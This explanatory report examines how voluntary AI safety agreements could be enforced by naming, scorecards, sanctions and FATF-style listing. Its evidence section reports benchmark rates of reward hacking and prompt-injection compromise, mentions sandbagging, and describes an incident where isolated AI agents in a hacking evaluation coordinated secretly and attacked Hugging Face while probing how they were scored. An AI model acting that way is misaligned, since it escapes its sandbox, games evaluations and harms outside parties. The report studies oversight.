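# Naming, Shaming and Coordinated Pressure Against AI Developers and States Outside Safety Agreements

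## Who stays outside AI safety agreements, and what can be done about it

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying an actor that falls short of a norm, in the hope that the reactions of customers, voters or other governments will make it change. Coordinated pressure goes further, with several actors agreeing to penalise the offender together, for example by refusing to sell or lend to it. Governments and campaigners have used both against polluters, money-laundering centres and states that test nuclear weapons. Both could now be used in AI, because leading developers and a number of governments have made safety promises that no law requires them to keep, and some of the most important players have stayed out of at least one of these promises.

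The AI safety organisations and agreements discussed here are voluntary, meaning that members have no legal duty to accept the safety guidelines. An outsider is a developer or state that has not joined a given organisation or agreement. A violator is an actor whose conduct falls short of the guidelines. Outsiders are not necessarily violators, because a company can follow the guidelines without joining, or join and then break them.

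### The arrangements, and what they provide for breach

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially joined, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

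The Seoul text has no clause on what happens to a company that fails to do this, and none on companies that never signed. It requires transparency, except about commercial secrets and information that would itself increase risk. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Accusing a Seoul signatory of a breach therefore mostly means accusing it of departing from its own document or never writing one, which is a much narrower charge than unsafe conduct.

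The Frontier Model Forum is a group of AI companies that work together on safety research and best practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders' announcement set conditions for joining, including a demonstrated commitment to safety, but named no penalty for members that stop meeting them. Unlike the signatories of an open pledge, the forum can still reject applicants.

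The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) is more recent. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Each company is to monitor its models in training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and send all the reports to an independent committee of its board. On 3 December the companies and administration officials set dates for these steps. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would implement the internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet.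 Anyone who later wants to accuse a signatory can therefore point to a missed deadline, such as the one for hiring an auditor, instead of having to argue about whether its controls are robust.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. None of its four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The Accord's wording, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, makes "every company that is training and deploying frontier models"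 responsible for robust controls, whether or not it signed. A company that ignores this faces no consequence under the Accord, but critics can quote the wording against it.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also known as the Paris Call, came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Governments and companies signed it. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories are to share warnings of serious incidents, and policy makers are to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

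The Paris text has no penalty for breach either, and no provision on non-signatories as such. Two passages do reach past the membership. In one, developers acknowledge the danger from people who strip the safeguards out of a model. In the other, on early warning, the commitment covers serious incidents in general, with no restriction to signatories' own systems, so an alert about an outsider's model would seem to fit within it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted the absence of shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, had no quarrel with the content; his objection, in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, was that nobody has the job of following up. That seems right, and it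 applies to all of these arrangements. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also voluntary, differs in having a binding law behind it.)

### Who is outside what

Sources disagree about which states signed in Paris. The Dutch government's page lists nine. Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* give six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, while Global News counts Japan as an endorser. The lists probably differ because some include governments that attended but did not sign. Al Bayan's Arabic-language report, *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, separates the two groups. The Dutch list matches France plus the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so whoever compiled it may have copied the guest list. The sources also differ by one on the number of companies.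 A body that means to criticise others for staying outside an agreement should first establish who signed it.

| Party | White House Accord (September 2026) | Paris Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI (SpaceX in the December list) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia | Did not sign | Signed |
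| Sakana AI | Did not sign | Signed according to Stanciuc; missing from Government.nl |
| United States | President signed | Did not sign; the Treasury Secretary took part in the talks |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Not parties | Signed |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Not parties | Lists disagree |
| China | Not a party | Did not sign |

Who counts as an outsider depends on the agreement. Google and Meta are inside the Washington text but outside the Paris one, and Microsoft is the reverse. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but neither of the later texts. States also move in and out. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed China, but not the United States or the United Kingdom, among the signatories of a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at an earlier Paris summit in February 2025. China was outside the November 2026 declaration too.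 That declaration remains open to new endorsements, so the table may well change again.

### Four cases that need different treatment

A member that breaks its word has already agreed that the norm is good, so only the facts are left to dispute. If an Accord signatory has no external auditor in January 2027, a critic can point that out without a theory of AI risk. The other members have a direct interest in objecting, because they bear the burden of complying while the defector benefits without it, and they already know whom to contact.

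An outsider that complies anyway needs nearly the opposite approach. Google did not sign in Paris, but it had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and under the Accord to use an external auditor, and these promises overlap with much of what the Paris developers agreed to do. If Google keeps them, treating it as an offender because it did not sign would teach other outsiders that good conduct brings them no benefit. Some developers may also be outside through no choice of their own. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported discontent among smaller labs, and a lab would struggle to show that it follows guidelines it has never seen. Publishing the guidelines and inviting such a lab to join would do more good than rebuking it.

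Open refusers decline to join an agreement and say why. The American vice president, JD Vance, did this at the February 2025 Paris summit, where he attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe and warned against association with authoritarian governments, according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*. Because such refusals are public, nobody has to prove them, but an accusation also tells the public little new, and a politician may even gain at home from the quarrel. The remaining options are to persuade refusers about the norm itself or to impose material penalties. It also matters what exactly they refuse. The British government declined the same declaration on grounds of national interest, yet it signed a separate cybersecurity agreement at the time and had co-sponsored the Seoul commitments nine months earlier.

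A secret violator, which may be a member or an outsider, claims to comply but does not. Publicity can add the most in this case because it tells customers and governments something new. But almost everything depends on evidence, and mistaken accusations are most likely here. The whistleblower channels in the Paris text are one of the few provisions in any of the arrangements that would help.

"Rogue state" is an older label for a government that rejects a widely held norm, openly or in secret, and accepts isolation as a result. American officials applied it in the 1990s to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration soon brought it back. Critics have always objected that powerful states choose whom to call rogue, and this objection is especially strong in AI. The Paris norm has six undisputed state signatories,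 so it is not yet widely held, at least formally. The two leading AI powers are both outside it, and neither is isolated. The label also condemns a whole government, whereas pressure needs to target specific conduct that the government could change. It also makes those who use it look like a bloc. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Her objection would presumably have been stronger if the signatories had called any state a rogue.

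### Free riders and the leverage condition

A developer can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still stay out of a safety agreement, or join and cheat, because of the free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from one developer's restraint, but that developer alone bears the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two developers, and that each loses 3 by holding back but brings a safety benefit of 2 to both. If both hold back, each ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival with 2. If neither does, both get 0. Each developer does better by 1 if it doesn't hold back, whatever the other does, so neither holds back even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

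More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to deliberately slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down by itself. American labs and policymakers have the same fear about competition from China.

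Outside pressure can change the sum. It works on a self-interested actor only if

p × L > B,

where p is the chance that others publicly establish the violation, L is the loss that then follows, and B is the gain from ignoring the norm. In the two-developer example B is 1, so an expected loss of more than 1 is enough to make restraint the better choice. To put it in money, imagine a company that would earn an extra $2 billion by skipping outside tests and releasing a model early, and that would lose $5 billion in contracts if this came out. It has a reason to run the tests only if it puts the chance of exposure above 40%. At a 10% chance, the loss would have to exceed $20 billion.

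Since p cannot rise above 1, better detection cannot deter a violator when L is smaller than B. For an open refuser, p is already 1, so deterrence depends only on whether L exceeds B. For a secret violator, p is usually the limiting term, and spending on detection may deter more than spending on penalties. In both cases, the violator acts on its own estimates of p and L, so a penalty it has not heard of will not deter it. The loss must also come soon enough to matter, since a developer that expects a decisive lead within a year may care little about losing a contract in three years.

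This simple form assumes that accusers never hit the innocent. Let q be the chance that an actor suffers the same loss although it complies. Compliance then costs it q × L in expectation, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × L > B.

In the money example, a 50% chance of exposure is enough when q is zero, because 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds 2. If compliant companies face a 20% chance of the same treatment, it is no longer enough, because (0.5 − 0.2) × 5 = 1.5. A body that punishes every outsider, compliant or not, makes p and q equal, so its pressure gives outsiders no reason to behave better. It may give them a reason to join, but a company can join without behaving much better if signing commits it to little.

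The second condition is that each member applying the pressure must find its own share worthwhile. The free-rider problem returns here, because every member wants the violator to change but would prefer that others bear the burden. Suppose ten members each value a change of course at 100, and each one that joins raises the chance of it by five percentage points. Joining is then worth 5 to the member and 50 to the group. If a member loses 8 by joining, none will join, although the group would be far better off if all did. In practice the burden is also uneven. A refusal to sell advanced chips hurts the chipmaker and its home government, while a member with no chips to sell loses nothing by voting for it. A group can address these problems by compensating the members that lose the most, making each member's promise conditional on the others', or penalizing members that stay out of the effort.

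The condition is a rough guide that leaves out some motives. Some executives would keep a safety promise even if p were zero. Others fall short because they lack the staff or money to comply, and they need help more than threats. In frontier AI, though, the stakes make B hard to dismiss. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI.

### From private contact to sanctions

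None of the four arrangements sets out a procedure for dealing with violators, so members who want to act have to devise one. They usually start with steps that demand little of them and are easy to reverse, then move to more demanding ones that are hard to reverse.

The first step is private contact, such as a letter or a call. This gives the accused a chance to correct a factual mistake or change its conduct without public embarrassment, and it keeps sensitive details out of circulation. Private contact imposes no loss by itself, so its pressure on an unwilling violator comes from what might follow. Channels between states are still limited. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but two months later VOA, citing Reuters, reported that it was not yet operational and that communication relied largely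 on direct contact between senior officials.

The next step is public naming, in which an accuser states that a particular actor did a particular thing and presents the evidence. At that point p becomes 1, and L depends on how customers, investors, employees and governments react. The accuser also risks its own reputation. Listing turns single accusations into a system, in which a body publishes a list of violators along with its criteria for inclusion and conditions for removal. The criteria let others predict who will be listed, and the removal conditions give a listed actor something to gain by changing, which a single denunciation often fails to do.

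The next option is to withhold supplies. Advanced AI depends on chips, data centres, cloud services and sometimes access to other companies' models, and sellers of any of these can refuse an actor they distrust. Competition law may forbid competing companies from agreeing among themselves to refuse. Governments have more freedom to coordinate, and some already have an agreement they could build on. In the San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain agreement of November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom undertake to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. However, its purpose is security of supply, and the State Department has said that Pax Silica, the wider initiative behind it, was not meant to isolate any one country. To use the declaration against a developer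 with poor safety practices, its members would have to agree on a new purpose for it, and probably on what counts as poor safety practices.

Only governments can impose sanctions in the strict sense, such as frozen assets or legal bans on doing business with the target. These sanctions can cause the largest losses and take the most agreement to set up. They are also slow to lift, so they should rest on better evidence than a private letter needs.

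There are good reasons to depart from the order. If a model is doing damage now, customers need a public warning the same day, and the private letter can go out alongside it. When a developer or state openly refuses to join, asking it privately about the facts is a waste of time, though bargaining privately over terms may not be. A threat to move to the next step works only if the members have already agreed to carry it out, which again raises the question of who would bear the burden.

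## Establishing that a developer or state ignores the guidelines

Even a private letter has to identify a particular guideline and an act or omission. Voluntary guidelines make this difficult because they tend to be vague, which makes it easier for many parties to sign them. Anyone who wants to check compliance first has to turn the wording into a test that a company can pass or fail.

### From a guideline to a test

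In July 2023, leading AI companies made several promises to the Biden White House, including to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. Companies often do this with a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a flaw. A year later, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the wording was so loose that even a bounty excluding many problems with the models arguably complied. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that technically met the promise but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The commitment includes no standard for judging whether such programmes are good enough.

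A usable test of whether a company follows a guideline needs an indicator, which is a question about one observable fact, such as whether the company's bug bounty covers jailbreaks. The tester also has to decide which evidence to accept, by what date the company must have acted, and how to score the answers, including missing ones.

The White House Accord's signatories promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. One test of that promise could be whether, on that date, the company had a signed contract with an auditor it does not partly own. Acceptable evidence could be a public announcement by either party or a copy of the contract shown to other members in confidence, and the possible answers could be "yes", "no" and "no evidence". A signatory might reasonably object that it never agreed to the ownership condition, since every choice that makes the test more precise also moves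 it away from the text the company signed. Publishing the test before the deadline would at least let the company dispute that interpretation before it has failed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most detailed exercise of this kind. It splits the eight White House commitments, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024, into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The evidence was limited to what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

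Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' wording. One commitment, for example, is to "empower" trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues passed a company if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks, a standard that only Google and Inflection met.

OpenAI had the highest total score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was about 53%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the time had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

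Those zeros mean only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about security. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That is a fair reason to criticize eleven companies for their silence, but not to accuse them of neglecting security.

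Passes can also mislead. The commitment on marking AI-generated content got the highest average, 92%, largely because companies with no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight companies that had such models, the average was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

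A body that intends to accuse someone should distinguish between "breached", "no evidence" and "not applicable". Suppose evidence shows that one company meets 15 of 30 indicators and fails the other 15, while a second company meets 15 and has published nothing about the rest. Both score 50% under a yes-or-no rule, but the body has grounds to accuse only the first and should send the second questions. Publishing the reason for every mark, as Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* does, also helps because a company can then correct a particular mistake instead of attacking the whole assessment.

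### Why scorecards disagree

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories when their deadline for publishing safety frameworks passed on 10 February 2025. Ten fell short on at least one component. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

Whether a company has published a framework is one of the simplest facts to establish in this field, but the records still have gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies, and four companies that joined the original sixteen signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve, and names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Its two lists cover eighteen of the twenty signatories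 and omit IBM and Samsung, which both signed in Seoul.

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, then judged the content of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion would have scored 51%. No signatory promised to meet these criteria in full, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke a promise. Many of the frameworks would be hard to break, because most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Even a clear promise is little proof of what a company does. xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues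 note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the broadest of these scorecards, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition, still the latest at the beginning of December, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. It draws on public material, press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

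| Scorecard | Standard | Evidence | Scoring | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments of 2023 | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 13% to 83% |
| The Midas Project | Seoul commitments, due 10 February 2025 | How far signatories had publicly fulfilled them | Letter grades | F to B- |
| Stelling and colleagues | Risk management in other high-risk industries | Published frameworks only | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100% | 8% to 34% |
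| Future of Life Institute | The institute's grading scales and the experts' judgment | Public material, press and survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Average of experts' letter grades | F to C+ |

The rankings differ because they use different standards. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind for its written commitments, while the Future of Life Institute, which also counts research and testing, put Google DeepMind well ahead. A company facing criticism will probably cite whichever ranking favors it.

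The choice of standard also limits what an accuser can claim. Wang and the Midas Project checked whether companies had kept their own promises. That method doesn't work for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments. An accuser must judge such companies by an external standard and can say only that they fall short of what others accept, which is a weaker charge than breaking a promise.

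Refusing to cooperate also lowers a company's grade, because answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which measures a company's politics more than its practices. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they took the bottom four places. xAI had answered in earlier editions, and it fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it did not. Careless companies may be less inclined to reply, or the experts may have had less information to give them credit for, and it is not possible to tell which from the grades.

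According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told AFP that the grading method did not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify the claims of companies that do answer and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A dishonest company can therefore get a better grade than one that does not answer. The grades are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving a violation.

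### Evidence about a developer or state that refuses access

A developer that answers no questions still publishes research papers, terms of use and sometimes model cards. These are good evidence of omissions, since anyone can check that a promised document is missing. They reveal little about unreleased models, because the developer chooses what to put in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the transparency of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. For states, the equivalent evidence includes laws, budgets and procurement notices, though much of a military programme will be secret. Interpreting even public records takes local knowledge. The Future of Life Institute, for example, briefs its graders on Chinese law, because Chinese companies work under binding rules and have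 less of a custom of publishing voluntary policies.

Once a model is on the market, outsiders can test it without the developer's help. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of 17 benchmarks that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Another benchmark hides malicious instructions in material the model processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

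Large differences like these are hard for a developer to explain away, but they don't show what the developer did before releasing the model. A company could skip every test it promised and still, by luck, release a model that scores well. A bad score breaches a guideline only if the guideline sets a limit on that score. Results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Google had the best model on hidden instructions, but another of its models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 62.8% on reward hacking, which was worse than Grok. Models may also conceal dangerous capabilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests are easiest to repeat on a model whose weights are public, since a company can alter a model on its own servers at any time.

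None of this covers models that a company uses only internally, and mostly employees know about those models. OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week before releasing the model in 2024, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the launch was safe. Outside testers could not have discovered this. But one employee sees only part of a company and may have a grievance, and corroborating the story can expose the whistleblower.

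American whistleblowers at AI companies also lack dedicated federal protection. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which Wiblin wrote after the November 2026 elections, lists such protection among the measures Congress might pass, along with mandatory incident reports. The Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up and publicize whistleblower policies. Someone inside a secret government programme takes a much greater risk by speaking out, and may face prison.

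Victims often know before anyone else that something has gone wrong, but they usually can't see why. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users' suicides. Such a lawsuit may produce better evidence than any scorecard, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records and a voluntary body cannot. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm and requires a victim who knows which system was involved, so it won't reveal a reckless risk that happens to harm nobody.

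Hardware is harder to hide than software. Analysts can combine satellite photographs, building permits, electricity supply and chip sales to estimate how much computing a site can do. In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a site that draws 100 megawatts and needs 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, can power 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, 90 days of training would use about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about forty times the threshold of 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

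An estimate like this can contradict a government's claim that it has no large AI programme. However, it gives only an upper limit on the computing used for training, because the same chips could be serving customers, and it contains no information about safety testing. It can also miss a developer that rents computing abroad, or one that needs less computing because it trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Scientists could detect CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, in air samples taken far from its source, but training a model releases nothing so distinctive.

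Evidence of a secret state programme would come mainly from intelligence agencies. They can intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into networks, but publishing their proof may reveal how they got it. Their governments may also be rivals of the accused state. In 2003, American officials cited intelligence to accuse Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors never found them, which gave other governments a lasting reason to ask for the evidence behind such accusations. The same difficulty already exists in AI. The Future of Life Institute records American allegations that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. Either claim may be true, but a voluntary body with only public sources should not present either as established.

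### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a developer's internal testing became visible to outsiders because it did damage. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. The probable source was identified a week after the attack ended, by the company that had the agents' records.

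METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, on 26 August 2026, 44 days after the attack ended. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

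Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own records, which might show the intrusions but not what the agents wrote to one another. METR's findings also change what one could accuse OpenAI of. Someone who had only Hugging Face's account might suspect a deliberate attack by a competitor or a criminal. METR's account points to a failure to keep the agents isolated and to notice that they were communicating, which is the sort of conduct that safety guidelines address. If OpenAI had kept quiet and let no outside investigators in, Hugging Face would still have known that it had been attacked, but perhaps not by whom.

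METR investigated after the damage, whereas an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, would be there beforehand. The evaluator could examine unreleased models, read training logs and ask whether managers had overruled the safety team. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September 2026 and committed his company to it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). *AI #197*, by the commentator Zvi, says OpenAI has since announced that it will allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

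An embedded evaluator is not much better than an employee if the company pays them, can dismiss them and can forbid them to publish. Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that a company can keep a promise to hire an auditor by choosing one with too little expertise or independence. The members of a voluntary body could solve some of these problems by choosing the evaluators themselves, paying them from a common fund and agreeing in advance which findings they may report. Developers outside the body will mostly refuse to admit these evaluators. If nearly all of a developer's competitors admitted them, its refusal would start to look suspicious, but it would still be weak evidence, since a company that follows the guidelines may also want to protect its trade secrets.

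### How often an accusation would be wrong

Even a good test produces many false accusations when violators are rare. Suppose 4 of 40 developers are violators, and a test catches 80% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers. On average, it flags 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 violators and 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 compliant developers, so 36% of its accusations are false.

If the body accuses a developer only when a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags it, the two checks together catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the violators, or 2.56 of the 4. They wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the 36 compliant developers, or 0.09. About 97% of the accusations are then right, but the body misses 36% of violators instead of 20%. If it instead accused every developer that either check flags, it would catch 96% of violators, but only about 52% of its accusations would be right.

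For a given loss, requiring a second check also makes deterrence slightly weaker, because it narrows the gap between a violator's risk and a compliant actor's (p − q in the leverage condition) from 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 to 0.64 − 0.0025, or about 0.64. The greater accuracy makes up for this if it leads customers and governments to react about 18% more strongly, which seems quite likely given that accusations based on one check would be wrong more than a third of the time.

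The reliability of an accusation depends on how common violators are. An accusation based on one failed check would be right only 29% of the time if 1 of the 40 developers were a violator, and 94% of the time if 20 were. This is a reason to start from a specific lead, such as a victim's complaint, rather than test everyone and accuse whoever fails. Counting silence as failure makes accusations even less reliable. If 9 of the 36 compliant developers published nothing, the test would wrongly flag at least those 9. Even if it also caught all 4 violators, at most 4 of 13 accusations, or 31%, would be right.

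The 97% figure depends on the checks being independent, which is difficult to arrange. The two researchers who scored each company for Wang's study worked separately but from the same kind of published documents, so an outdated web page could have misled both. If the second check always repeated the first one's mistakes, accuracy would stay at 64%. Outside testing of a released model or an employee's testimony would complement a reading of company documents better than a second reading would. For an unreleased model there may be only one source, so the body usually has enough evidence to question the developer but not yet to accuse it.

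## How to make a public accusation, and who should make it

Once a voluntary body has put its questions to a developer, it needs a procedure for what to do next. The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that issues recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. No treaty makes these recommendations binding, but since 2000 FATF has publicly named countries that fall short of them, including many that never joined it.

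### How FATF names countries

FATF's first attempt was the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories exercise of 2000 to 2006. It judged countries against 25 published criteria, which covered problems such as anonymous bank accounts, company registers that hid the real owners, refusal to help foreign investigators, and too little staff or money to enforce the law. Officials from member countries reviewed 47 jurisdictions outside FATF, sent them draft reports to comment on, and listed 23 of them, 15 in June 2000 and eight in 2001. The first list included Russia, Israel and Liechtenstein as well as several small island states. A country came off the list once it had passed the missing laws and begun to apply them. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama came off within a year, and Myanmar was the last to do so, in October 2006. Russia left the list in 2002 and joined FATF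 the next year.

All 23 were outsiders, which looked like a double standard. FATF has no power of enforcement, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) noted, but it can discipline members by suspending those that do not comply in time. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria, which then agreed to abolish anonymous savings accounts. Members and outsiders now go through the same listing process, and Argentina, Greece and Turkey were all FATF members when it listed them.

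Today a team of experts, usually officials from other countries, visits the country being assessed, checks its laws and how well they work, and discusses a draft report with the government. If the final report is bad enough, the country normally has about a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it. FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious gaps but have agreed to a plan for closing them. Countries on the black list are not cooperating, and FATF calls on governments to make their banks take extra precautions with these countries or limit business with them. In February 2021 nineteen countries were on the grey list and two, Iran and North Korea, were on the black list, according to *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Myanmar joined the black list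 in 2022.

### What the lists achieved

Grey-listing does not forbid any transaction, but it gives foreign banks a reason to pull back. Regulators can fine a bank that handles dirty money, so banks check every customer in a listed country more closely, and some customers are not worth the expense. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) calls this market enforcement and argues that it works when investors trust the assessor and the listed countries compete for capital.

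Morse used a survival model, which estimates how soon an event happens, to test whether listing led countries to make the financing of terrorism a crime. One version in the article's appendix follows 132 countries from 2010, 72 of which passed such a law. At any given time, a listed country without the law was nearly nine times as likely to pass one as a similar unlisted country. Other versions give ratios between about 6 and 10. The effect was larger in countries with closer ties to international markets, as one would expect if banks were the enforcers. Countries that merely qualified for listing were not clearly faster than others to pass a law.

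These effects are large, but FATF picked countries because they lacked certain laws and then gave them a plan to pass those laws. Listing therefore brought political attention and clear instructions as well as pressure from banks, and the model cannot fully separate these causes.

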